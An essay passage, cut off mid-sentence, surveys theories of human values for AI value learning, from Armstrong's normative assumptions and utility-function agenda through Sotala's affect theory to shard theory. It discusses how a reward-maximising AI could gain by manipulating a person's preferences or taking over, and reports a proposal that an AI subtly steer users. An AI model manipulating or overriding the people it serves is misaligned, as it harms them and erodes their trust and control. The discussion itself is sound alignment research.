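It is also unclear how much the proof implies for real machine learning, which controls complexity in other ways. In a note on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a shorter version of the argument, Rohin Shah says the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggestive for other techniques. Armstrong and Mindermann do extend it to measures that count running time as well as program length. They also consider requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the trivial pairs, but one could still meet the requirement by using one trivial pair in half of all situations and another in the rest, so that the complexities balance.

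### Normative assumptions

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. If you saw Nora switch off her alarm, you would probably think that she wants to get up earlier and finds it hard. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they haven't learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, which favour one planner and reward over another when both produce the same behaviour. Preference training makes such an assumption, that people are rational apart from random noise, even when its developers think they are only fitting data.

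A reader of Armstrong's post thought that obvious assumptions would be enough to rule out most of the dangerous reward functions. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he argued that a reward function that prefers the stabbing is clearly wrong, and that a large set of such examples should eliminate most of the others. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a great many remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought the "obvious" assumptions would turn out to be tricky once somebody wrote them down. Another reader gave the example of an AI that assumes people are better than chance at getting what they want. If human actions are in fact making a terrible future more likely, the AI may infer that people want that future.

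The first reader has a point. The theorem shows that an AI needs some normative assumption, but it doesn't show that good ones are hard to find, and "people rarely stab themselves by mistake" is an excellent one. It is much harder to find an assumption that gives the right answer about the alarm clock, where people's behaviour is regular but they still call it a mistake. Some have suggested counting a change in behaviour as damage if it lowers a person's evolutionary fitness, but then a couple who use contraception would count as malfunctioning. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

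Armstrong's own first suggestion was regret, in the everyday sense. Turchin and Denkenberger quote his assumption that "feelings and expressions of regret encode true reward information". For example, a guest might finish a bowl of potato chips and then say she wishes she had saved her appetite for dinner. Without the assumption, an AI can treat her complaint as another rewarding action and conclude that she enjoys both chips and complaining. The assumption requires the AI to assign a lower reward to eating the chips than to stopping, and to attribute her failure to stop to her planner.

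Turchin and Denkenberger object that somebody might have a "hyper-regret disorder" and regret every choice. Say Omar accepts a job in another city and regrets it, and would equally have regretted turning it down. A literal reading of the assumption implies that

$$R(\text{accept})<R(\text{decline})\quad\text{and}\quad R(\text{decline})<R(\text{accept})$$

which is impossible. His regret contains no information about which option he prefers. A designer might try to compare how much he regrets each choice. If he regrets accepting at 6 out of 10 and would have regretted declining at 9, perhaps he was right to accept. But this requires a figure for a choice he never made, and a further assumption that his general gloom affects both figures equally. Ordinary regret is misleading too. Many people would regret not buying a lottery ticket if their usual numbers came up, although they had good reasons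 not to buy it. So regret is useful evidence about some choices, but it can't define what a person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person's head. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob is playing very confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money, and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and be calling so that he can win a large pot and feel good about himself.

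If Alice were a computer program, her code could show what she wants. If it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she wants Bob. The code can therefore reveal different goals behind the same behaviour, but only to a reader who knows what the variables stand for, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled. Choosing to infer a person's goals from her internal workings is also a normative assumption, which Armstrong made the starting point of his next proposal.

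### Armstrong's plan for building a utility function

In June 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function. He put the chance that it would lead to a safe AI at 10% or a little more, and thought it much more likely that some of its ideas would help other methods.

Armstrong's basic unit is the *partial preference*, which he defines as a comparison, inside a person's mental models, between two situations that differ in one respect. People rarely compare whole worlds when they think about what they want. They think things like "I'd rather be rich than poor" or "this would be worse if anyone saw it". Armstrong says that his definition is a choice, not a fact about the world. The impossibility results don't apply to it, because they are about behaviour, and a mental model is part of the process that produces behaviour.

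Armstrong suggests identifying what a part of someone's mental model refers to by checking what it predicts. If some pattern in Nora's brain reliably varies with the amount of money she has, it probably represents her wealth. But at any moment she is thinking about very few of her preferences. The rest have to come from hypothetical questions, and questions can change what a person wants. Armstrong therefore allows only *one-step hypotheticals*, which are short enough not to lead her through a chain of reasoning. Nora could be asked "Would you rather live near your sister?" but not after an hour's lecture on the duties of sisters.

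Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong wants to give less weight to answers about very strange situations, since the person has no experience of them and her concepts may not apply. He also wants to remove preferences that rest on factual mistakes. If she wants to date someone only because she wrongly believes it would make her happy and respected, the AI should drop the wish for the date but keep the wish for happiness and respect.

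The program then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations the person hasn't considered, and adds them up:

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

where $u_i(x)$ measures how well an outcome $x$ satisfies preference $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. Armstrong calls these *meta-preferences* and uses them to raise or lower the weights of the others. They don't automatically win. A vague wish to be more conventional shouldn't cancel someone's love for an unsuitable partner.

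Suppose an assistant has to decide when to show Nora work messages that arrive during dinner. Her answers to short questions reveal two relevant preferences. She wants to hear about problems quickly, with an illustrative weight of 6, and to have an undisturbed dinner with her family, with a weight of 3. She also wishes she worried less about work, and this meta-preference lowers the first weight, say to 4.

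| When the assistant shows the messages | Hears quickly | Undisturbed dinner | Total with weights 6 and 3 | Total with weights 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| After dinner | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Next morning | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The meta-preference changes the assistant's choice from interrupting dinner to waiting until dinner is over, a compromise that nobody had to program in. Armstrong expects this to happen often, because two preferences are rarely completely opposed. The exact size of the adjustment doesn't matter much here either, since the assistant would wait until after dinner for any first weight between 1.2 and 4.8. But if Nora's wish to worry less were strong enough to lower the weight to 1, the assistant would hold her messages until the next morning. Armstrong gives no rule for how far a meta-preference should move a weight, so a designer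 would have to decide.

The last step is to check that the finished utility function isn't terrible. The assistant could easily satisfy the two preferences above by getting Nora fired, since no more problems would arrive and dinner would be quiet. Armstrong's main protection is to include all of her preferences, among them surely a strong one for keeping her job. He still wants a separate check by the designers, an AI, or something like Yudkowsky's Last Judge. One could ask what standard they would use, since any objection is itself a preference that the process should have included. He answers that some worries, such as the fear of a world that looks attractive but is secretly awful, are about the result as a whole and fit badly into a list of partial preferences.

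Armstrong's procedure corrects a person's factual beliefs but, unlike Yudkowsky's extrapolation, doesn't otherwise try to make her wiser. If she is bigoted or selfish, her utility function will reflect that, unless she wishes she weren't. Armstrong leaves it to others to work out how to combine different people's utility functions.

### Objections to the plan

Readers doubted several of the agenda's steps. One step relied on standard machine learning to extend partial preferences to every possible situation. One reader valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have them, and didn't see how machine learning could find out. Armstrong agreed that current techniques could not do this. He moved the problem to the earlier step of working out what a person's concepts refer to, where it is just as hard.

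Another reader wasn't convinced that the result should be a utility function, even if preferences must be combined in some formal way. Armstrong concedes that human preferences are very far from being a utility function. He wants one because he expects that a self-modifying system would keep it unchanged, while other kinds of preferences might drift unpredictably. That is a reason to give an AI a stable target, but it isn't evidence that a utility function describes a person well. A weighted sum also can't represent the incomplete preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

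Another objection is that the mental models may not exist until somebody asks. Someone who has never considered whether she wants tea or coffee this afternoon may picture a large coffee and a small tea, and choose the coffee because of how the question was put. Armstrong replied that her tastes, her general liking for pleasure, and her views about how to make such choices would settle most cases. But in an experiment that Turchin and Denkenberger mention, participants explained why they preferred certain faces when they had in fact chosen different ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm concluded that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong. If so, even a short hypothetical question may produce an explanation that the person has just made up. Armstrong would prefer to find the mental models directly in the brain, perhaps with a much better scanner.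 But an AI that could read brains that well would be powerful before it had learned anyone's values, and might act dangerously in the meantime.

Armstrong himself points out that people dislike being told what they want. If an AI announced Nora's true preferences, she might well reject them just because a machine had worked them out. He suggests involving her in the process, and also that the AI could subtly steer her towards the result once its designers are confident the result is safe. A reader objected that Nora would trust the AI much less if she found out. The objection seems right, especially for this plan, which restricts the AI to short questions so that it can't influence her answers.

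The appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why such influence is tempting to a system that maximises reward. Suppose a system is 99% sure of a person's real reward function and gives a 1% chance to an alternative on which whatever she does after a manipulation is what she truly wants. Leaving her alone is worth 10. If it manipulates her into wanting something very easy to supply, the outcome is worth 9 on the real function and 1,000 on the alternative. The expected value is then

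$$0.99\times 9+0.01\times 1000=18.91$$

so it manipulates her, although it is almost certain that this is bad for her. The numbers are again invented, but the structure is theirs. If she is irrational, the system has a reason to take over even when it has no doubts about her reward function, because it can then pursue her goals better than she does.

Armstrong published the agenda as a plan, without experiments. *Full toy model for preference learning* later applied the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences. Working through the example suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the agenda's.

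### Later work on learning from imperfect people

Other researchers accepted that they needed assumptions and asked how weak these could be. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a simulated person's planner instead of specifying the person's bias. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, they either assumed that the planner was close to rational or gave the network some tasks with known rewards. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network is a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They recommended a middle course between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

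It also matters how wrong an assumption can be before the inferred values become useless. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny error in the model of the human can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary picks the error. Under further conditions, which they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) were more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they worked out exactly how far behaviour may differ from the standard models before the inference fails, and concluded that very mild differences can lead to very large errors. These results are more worrying in practice than the original theorem, because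 engineers always assume something about people and their assumptions are always slightly wrong.

Language models have since become an obvious source of normative assumptions. Their training text is full of people calling each other's choices foolish, weak or understandable, so a current model will readily infer that Nora wants to get up earlier. A developer who relies on this inference is still making a normative assumption, namely that what people write about each other's mistakes can be trusted. This is probably a better assumption than near-perfect rationality, at least where people mostly agree. But if a patient stops taking a medicine that keeps him stable, because he feels dull on it, some writers would call this a symptom of his illness and others a reasonable choice about how to live. The model's answer will depend on which writers it learned from.

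## Values as learned concepts built on inborn drives

If a patient stops taking a medicine that makes him feel dull, an outsider can only guess whether his illness or his values made him stop. A theory of how people come to value things might make that guess more accurate. Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out such a theory in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016). He suggests that people's values are concepts, such as friendship or owning a home, that their brains have linked with reward. In his theory, people's feelings about a concept store how much they value it.

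In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates future reward, and is normally unrelated to human values. Sotala thinks that the brain also learns a value function, and that a person's values are the form in which the brain stores it.

### Four complaints against utility functions

Economists who study revealed preferences ignore the reasons behind a choice. Sotala grants that this has been very useful for modelling behaviour, but he thinks it makes a utility function a poor definition of values. He considers the usual objection, that people's choices are inconsistent, far from the most serious problem.

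Sotala starts with inner conflict. In a test called Less Is More, a child sees a tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from the tray she *doesn't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, even though they understand the rule. Going by their choices, they prefer two treats to five. The researchers didn't report how the children felt, but Sotala presumes that they weren't happy and wouldn't want anyone to model their preferences that way. Adults have similar trouble. In an example from MIRI's *New paper*, a short summary of the theory, someone has conflicting preferences about whether to study for an exam, and her choice depends on much more than a comparison of two numbers.

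He also complains that a utility function ignores what an experience is like. Someone may feel driven to do something she doesn't enjoy, and he thinks this should count for less than something she both wants and enjoys. He also objects that a utility function doesn't describe how values change, so an AI system couldn't use one to predict what a teenager will care about at forty. It also provides no way to extend old values to new circumstances, as lawmakers had to do when aircraft began to fly over private land.

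Some of this criticism overstates the limits of utility functions, which can assign numbers to feelings, or to whole lives in which tastes change. When Sotala published a draft of his criteria in November 2015 as *Desiderata for a model of human values*, a reader objected that utility functions needn't depend only on objective states of the world. Sotala agreed that human values often refer to things that are hard to define in terms of such states. But an engineer who knows that a utility function can include feelings still doesn't know which feelings matter or how much. Sotala's criticisms therefore hold against a theory that consists only of a utility function.

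### How reward turns into a value

Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, but no animal can observe how its lunch affects the number of its great-grandchildren. It can observe hunger, pain and sweetness. Sotala therefore begins with work by Singh and colleagues on which reward function evolution should favour. In symbols, the best one is

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim E}\left[F(h_{r,e})\right]$$

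where $e$ is an environment from the range $E$ in which the species lives, $h_{r,e}$ is the life that an agent with reward function $r$ leads there, and $F$ measures the fitness of that life. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could do nothing for their fitness in the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded them during that half for simple actions that they would need later. This could explain why children enjoy play and exploration for their own sake.

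Reward often arrives long after the actions that led to it, so the brain also has to learn which situations are promising. It can do this by passing value backwards. If situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, then

$$V(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward in $s$ itself and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts whatever comes later. Suppose that seeing a snake is worth −8 to a man, that $\gamma$ is 0.5, and that nothing else about his day matters. Arriving at a zoo with a snake house then has a value of −4, an invitation to the zoo −2, and lunch with the friend who might invite him −1. The numbers are invented, but Sotala cites a self-help book on acceptance and commitment therapy that describes fears spreading in this way, from snakes to zoos to any occasion on which someone might suggest a zoo. He counts the resemblance as evidence that feelings behave like a value function.

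Nobody meets the same situation twice, so the brain has to treat some situations as alike. Sotala expects it to group those that lead to the same reward. Four streets that look nothing alike may each be one turn away from a bakery, and a hungry person benefits from having a single concept for all of them. His main evidence is a DeepMind program that played 49 Atari games about as well as a professional games tester. In *Space Invaders*, the program represented two screens similarly if they had similar values, even when they looked different. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because DeepMind trained the program to predict value, so its representations had to reflect value, whereas a brain learns to predict much besides reward.

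People find many concepts slightly pleasant or unpleasant to think about, a quality psychologists call *affect*. Sotala suggests that affect stores at least part of the value function. He then defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which we were previously rewarded, and that we have come to value for their own sake.

Suppose a man baked bread with his grandmother as a boy. He enjoyed the warm kitchen and her company, and the idea of home-made bread took on some of that feeling. If he still cares about home-made bread thirty years after her death, it has become an *intrinsic* value, one that survives the loss of the original reward. He may also like Fridays because Friday is payday. If his employer moves payday to Monday and he stops caring about Fridays, they had only *instrumental* value for him.

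Surveys offer some support for the role of affect. In a representative sample of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it, independently of general worldview. Among high-school students, feelings about mental images of health-related behaviours predicted how much the students engaged in them. But these correlations don't show that the feelings store expected reward. The behaviour may instead produce the feeling, for example if smoking leads a student to like the image of a cigarette.

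Sotala extends the account to morality using the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that most moral judgements are quick intuitions and that the reasons come afterwards. Haidt tells people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately call it wrong, but then give reasons that the story excludes, such as birth defects. On Sotala's theory, the judgement comes from the strong negative affect attached to the concept of incest, which may exist because natural selection made people averse to sex with their siblings.

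Culture adds to these feelings. In Orissa in India, some temples allow foreigners and dogs near the entrance, bathed worshippers in the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest in the inner sanctum. A child who spends years learning where she may stand forms a concept of purity, so when she later hears an abstract doctrine about sacredness, it seems obvious to her.

### Wanting and liking

People usually want what they like, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting and liking depend on separate brain processes. Liking is close to how good something tastes, and wanting is close to appetite or craving. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other.

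Wanting and liking can both change with the state of the body. Rats normally dislike intense salt and avoid it, but when researchers deprived them of salt, they began to want it and like it. They wanted it even before they had tasted it in their deprived state. Sotala thinks this is what we would expect from a value function, since the worth of salt depends on how much the body needs it.

The split between wanting and liking is awkward for a theory in which feelings store values, because people can want something without any pleasant feeling about it. Sotala responds by focusing on liking. He tentatively suggests that the values that matter to people are the ones they enjoy, and that wanting without liking is closer to a compulsion.

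The experiment doesn't support Sotala's choice of liking over wanting. The salt-deprived rats wanted salt before they had any chance to enjoy it, so wanting acted as a value function, which estimates future reward. Liking came with the taste itself and looks more like the reward. Sotala prefers liking because he thinks an AI system should serve it. That is a normative assumption, though it sounds reasonable in cases like that of a person who keeps checking her phone at night and hates doing it.

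It sounds less reasonable for a woman who visits a dying friend every week. She doesn't enjoy the visits, but she would be appalled if an assistant cancelled them. Sotala could answer that her warm feelings about loyalty give the visits their value. But then "liking" includes approval of an abstract idea, which is very different from a rat's reaction to salt, and the research on rats no longer supports the distinction he needs.

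### What a value learner would do with the theory

Sotala's extraction method starts with a list of what rewards a particular person, such as food, company or a sense of competence. The AI system would discover most of this list itself, then map her concepts and the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. If it were unsure about an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how much reward she would get from living in it, and hence how she would come to value it. Sotala doesn't explain how to measure the affect of thousands of concepts in one person, so the method is still only an outline.

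The old American rule that landowners control everything above their land shows what the map might add. A system that knows only that a farmer prefers unlimited control to limited control will object on his behalf to every aeroplane. If it also knows that he came to value owning land because it let him raise animals, build a house and keep strangers out of his yard, it can recognise that an aeroplane two miles up affects none of this, while one just above his henhouse does. It can then propose a limit on how high his property extends, with some idea of where the limit should be.

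Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 1946. Justice Douglas wrote that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. The plaintiffs were chicken farmers whose birds had died of fright under low military flights, and the Court agreed that those flights had taken property from them. Sotala assumes that the new rule was acceptable because landowners lost so little, though the passage he quotes from Douglas is about the burden on airlines.

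His own definition complicates the case. If a farmer has come to value control of his land for its own sake, that value no longer depends on the chickens. He may resent an aeroplane at any height, and tracing the origin of the feeling can't show that he is wrong. The system needs a further rule for deciding when a value's origin limits how far it extends.

A person's values can also conflict, and Sotala wants the system to predict how she would resolve the conflict. In Haidt's example, abortion may feel wrong to someone when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. She goes back and forth until one side feels right, and the system could simulate this process and suggest perspectives she has missed. Sotala notes that the result may depend on which dilemma she considers first, because the intuitions she overrides in one dilemma may be weaker in the next.

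Sotala sees an opportunity in the possibility that someone's values could settle in several different ways. An AI system might nudge her towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided that this is acceptable under her present values. The same condition would stop the system from rewriting her brain to increase her reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat an AI system's incentive to shape its user's preferences as a danger, and Sotala's only protection against it is the user's consent. That protection is weak if the system also chooses which perspectives she considers before consenting.

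### Sotala's eight criteria

The 2016 paper lists eight criteria for a theory of human values. The first four test whether the theory is correct, and the rest test whether it would help to build a value learner. The list differs slightly from the 2015 draft, which had separate criteria for being useful for AI safety and for explaining what values do in the mind. Sotala candidly applies the criteria to his own theory.

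| A theory of values should | Sotala's verdict on his own theory |
|---|---|
| Be psychologically realistic | Partly: it draws on research into emotion and morality but omits unemotional reasoning |
| Allow for differences between people | Yes: different things reward different people |
| Be testable | Not yet: it makes no new predictions |
| Fit existing theories | Moderately: it doesn't cover sociology, for example |
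| Cover every kind of value | Yes: any concept can be a value |
| Represent inner conflict and desires about desires | Partly: it doesn't explain why people act against them |
| Represent changing values | Yes: the brain keeps updating its value function |
| Extend old values to new situations | Possibly: by simulating how a person would respond |

The theory clearly meets three criteria, but it meets two of them too easily. If any concept can be a value and anything can be a reward, the theory fits every person and every value, so no observation could count against it. Schwartz's theory covers fewer kinds of value, but data could contradict it. Sotala left new predictions to follow-up work.

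He also mentions evidence that his theory would not have predicted. In moral dilemmas, less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements, such as approving of sacrificing one person to save several. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory did predict this, because it holds that people make some moral judgements by feeling and others by reasoning. If some moral values come from reasoning, a map of a person's feelings will not include them.

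Sotala's theory is disappointing on inner conflict, since his first complaint against utility functions was that they handle it poorly. The theory can represent a drug user's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it doesn't explain why the user takes the drug anyway. Sotala suspects that separate parts of the mind pursue short-term and long-term reward and that the short-term part sometimes wins. That may be true, but an AI system would still have to decide whether both parts express the user's values. The theory does improve on Sezener's single reward function, which can't naturally represent the conflict.

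### Three related proposals

Other researchers' proposals combine inborn drives with learning in different proportions. Suppose Priya sends £20 a month to families who lost their homes in an earthquake in a country she has never visited. Nearly everyone would say this expresses one of her values, but the proposals explain it in different ways.

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Sarma and Hay begin with what humans share with other mammals. They rely on affective neuroscience, a field in which Jaak Panksepp identified seven emotional systems. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) lists these as seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, play and panic or grief. Sarma and Hay informally describe human values as the product of these mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. Priya's gift would then begin with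 the care system, which makes mammals look after their young. Cognition lets her imagine families she can't see, and her culture has taught her that strangers matter.

They want an AI system to use this as a starting point when it infers goals from behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a reward function $R$ depends on how well it explains the behaviour and on how plausible it was beforehand:

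$$P(R\mid\text{behaviour})\ \propto\ P(\text{behaviour}\mid R)\,P(R)$$

If a father leaves work whenever the nursery phones, he may care about his daughter or he may enjoy the drive. Both motives explain his behaviour equally well at first. A system with built-in knowledge of mammalian care can give the first explanation a much higher prior probability, $P(R)$, without studying his other car journeys. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), by Sarma, Hay and Adam Safron, presents the main advantage of a better initial structure as the possibility of learning from fewer examples.

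Sarma and Hay's formula is a sensible use of psychology, but it isn't yet a theory of values because it doesn't explain how its three ingredients combine. Knowing that rage is one of the seven systems helps a machine explain why a man wants revenge, but not decide whether to help him. Sotala at least proposes a mechanism, in which the feeling attached to one concept can spread to others.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, posted "The Computational Anatomy of Human Values" on LessWrong in April 2023. He thinks that values are mainly concepts expressed in language, which people absorb from their culture, and that inborn drives only loosely constrain these values. Hunger and pain control behaviour when they are strong, but people in rich countries are rarely hungry. For most of the day they have no strong inborn reward to pursue, so they act on what they have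 learned they should do.

In Millidge's account, the brain first learns the concepts behind our values by predicting what people say and do, much as a language model learns from text. Reward becomes attached to these concepts afterwards and spreads to associated concepts. If everyone Priya admires mentions generosity and foreign aid together, her good opinion of generosity will spread to foreign aid, whether or not the two are logically connected. Millidge thinks propaganda works in the same way. He also draws on shard theory, according to which reward builds up many separate influences on what a person does, each dependent on the situation.

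Sotala also treats values as concepts with feelings attached, but he expects reward to shape the concepts from the start. Such differences affect how stable a theorist expects a value to be. If Priya's friends began to call foreign charity naive, Millidge would expect her to adopt their view fairly easily, because she learned the concept from people like them. Someone who traces the gift to mammalian care would expect her giving to be more stable. Psychologists haven't settled the matter. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, review mechanisms such as reinforcement and imitation, and write that research on values has so far neglected how culture shapes them.

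Millidge draws the optimistic conclusion that a language model should form concepts of honesty or kindness similar to people's without any map of the brain, because it learns from the same kind of material as they do. He thinks it is harder to train the model to act on these concepts, and to keep doing so when something searches hard for ways around them. He warns that his account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. Language models now discuss human values fluently, which supports his prediction that they can learn such concepts. But they could learn them from text even if human values had a different origin, so their fluency doesn't test his account of that origin.

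In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025), Roger Dearnaley proposes that an AI system should take "human values" to mean the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These include simple tastes, such as a liking for flowers and mild weather, as well as the sense of fairness and other compromises that let people live in groups. He admits that evolutionary psychology can't yet describe these preferences in detail and that many of its hypotheses are plausible but untested. He wants to give AI systems this definition and a field of research, and expects them to do most of the remaining work.

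The definition gives only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. It ranks killing everyone as terrible, but the question of how to balance individual freedom against group cohesion may have no answer, or a different answer in each society. When a reader objected that human values conflict, Dearnaley replied that he meant only the part that the great majority share, and that the definition doesn't cover the rest. This keeps it from imposing one society's answer on another, but a system will often have to act in cases the definition doesn't rank.

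The same reader thought that evolutionary psychology would favour loyalty to one's own tribe, and called universal concern for humanity "a late and strange development". If so, Priya's gift to distant strangers seems to be a quirk of her culture. Dearnaley answered that in a connected world with nuclear weapons, people should think of the tribe as the whole species and its pets. He reached this advice, which may be excellent, by reasoning about present conditions rather than from the preferences that evolved on the savannah.

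Dearnaley treats harmful tastes similarly. People evolved to love sugar when it was scarce, and now many eat too much of it. When an evolved preference has become harmful and there is no easy fix, he would ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which is close to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Another reader pointed out that this continues Yudkowsky's proposal instead of replacing it, and Dearnaley conceded that "alternative" in his title was an oversimplification. An evolutionary definition of values is also directly open to the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad examine, which challenge values based on their evolutionary origins.

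### How firm is the psychology?

Panksepp identified his seven systems largely by stimulating regions deep in animals' brains and observing their behavior. Other psychologists, most prominently Lisa Feldman Barrett, deny that fear or anger has a dedicated circuit. They think the brain constructs each emotion from more general ingredients, including pleasantness, arousal and concepts the person has learned. If they are right, an AI system that assumes seven inborn emotions starts from the wrong list. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* acknowledges "major controversies" in these fields and presents the division into mammalian values, cognition and culture as just one way to frame the problem.

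Sotala's theory depends less on the outcome of this dispute. It needs pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which both camps accept, and he describes emotion as a blend of pleasantness and arousal. He does assume that people's appraisals, such as the judgement that something is lost for good, evolved to identify important situations, but he isn't committed to any fixed number of emotions.

Failed replications threaten all of these proposals. In 2015, a large team repeated 100 published psychology studies and obtained a statistically significant result in only 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. The same year, Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged one of Sotala's own examples, Haidt's story of the brother and sister. They reported that many people who read the story didn't believe that nothing bad would come of it. If so, those readers cited harm as a sincere reason, not as an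 excuse for a feeling.

How much an error in the psychology matters depends on how an engineer uses it. If she uses Panksepp's list only to set the prior $P(R)$, a mistake slows learning, but enough evidence about a particular person can correct it, as long as she hasn't given the truth a probability of zero. If she uses the list to define what counts as a value, evidence can't correct a mistake, because the system will interpret all evidence through the definition. Sarma and Hay's modest use of affective neuroscience is therefore safer than Dearnaley's use of evolutionary psychology, even if the two fields are equally unreliable.

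### Reward or desire?

Even a perfect psychological account of how humans value things would not settle which kind of valuing an AI system should learn. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that we have desires and preferences of various kinds and, if our brains use reinforcement learning, reward functions as well. He asks which of these an AI system should learn and promote, and assesses the human reward function as a candidate.

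One argument for serving people's reward rather than their desires is that desires, if they are largely predictions of reward, can be wrong. Suppose Helen expects a reward of 8 from choir concerts but reliably gets 3, while an evening at home gives her 5. A system that served her desires would book the ticket, while one that served her reward would suggest staying in, and she might be grateful for the suggestion.

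Evolution shaped reward to produce descendants, but people care about much else. A man who bakes his grandmother's bread, for example, wants to make that bread. His desire began as a prediction of reward, but he no longer treats it as one. If a system gave him the same pleasant feeling with a pill, it would satisfy his reward function completely, but he could fairly complain that it hadn't given him what he wanted.

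Sotala's definition favours the baker, since it identifies values with the concepts a person has come to care about for their own sake. His method for unfamiliar situations favours the pill, because it estimates how much reward the person would receive and how he would then come to feel. The system would also have to check whether the man would approve of the change by his present values, and he presumably wouldn't. But those values were formed before the pill existed, and Sotala wanted a theory that could extend them to new things without just returning the old answer.

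## Values as situation-dependent influences formed by reward

*Shard theory* tries to explain how reward can lead people to want things themselves, not just the feelings those things produce. For example, a man whose taste for his grandmother's bread came from reward may still refuse a pill that feels exactly like eating it, because he wants the bread. In *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) describe a person's values as many separate influences on her decisions, called *shards*. Past reward has strengthened each shard, and each becomes active only in certain situations. Sotala also traces values to reward, but he treats a value as a concept with a feeling attached, while Pope, Turner and colleagues define a shard by its effect on decisions.

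### From a smile to a friendship

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. First, most of its circuits start out more or less random and have to learn what they do. Second, the brain learns much of this by constantly predicting what it will perceive and think next. Third, the brain also does reinforcement learning. Genes build a crude reward system, and the brain strengthens thoughts that have led to reward, making them more likely to recur in similar situations.

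CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, uses friendship as its example. Say four-year-old Maya pulls a silly face and a boy called Ben smiles at her, which triggers her reward system. Her brain then has to work out which recent thoughts led to the reward, a step called *credit assignment*. It strengthens thoughts such as "Ben is over there" and "pull a face", so she is more likely to have them the next time he is nearby.

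Meanwhile, predicting what Ben will do teaches her that he loves dinosaurs and cries when his mother leaves. The influence can now attach to Ben himself, not just his smile. Once she can plan ahead, inviting him over for Saturday also leads to reward, so the influence spreads to her planning. At ten, she may refuse to join in a joke about him even when he isn't there to smile or frown, because she cares what happens to him, not because she is calculating her reward.

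Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. Suppose Ben asks Maya to help him move house on a wet Saturday. She has a shard for friendship that favours helping him and one for comfort that favours staying on the sofa. Bidding is a metaphor for how an active shard influences her thinking, which it does in whatever ways have previously led to the kind of plan it favours. The friendship shard might remind her of how Ben once helped her. Its influence will probably be stronger if he asks in person than if his message arrives when she is already under a blanket.

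If Maya's values were a single fixed ranking, at least one of her two possible answers would be a mistake. Under shard theory, both can express her values. This seems true to life, but an assistant managing her calendar would still need to know which answer to act on, and the theory doesn't determine that.

### Why reward needn't be the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a learner needn't come to want the reward that shaped it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If you get pizza with friends after work, the taste triggers reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". This process is called credit assignment. If you weren't thinking about reward, there are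 no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But someone who ate the pizza to activate her reward circuitry would become a little more of a reward optimiser.

The mathematics of some learning algorithms makes the same point. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, the change to the network after an action is

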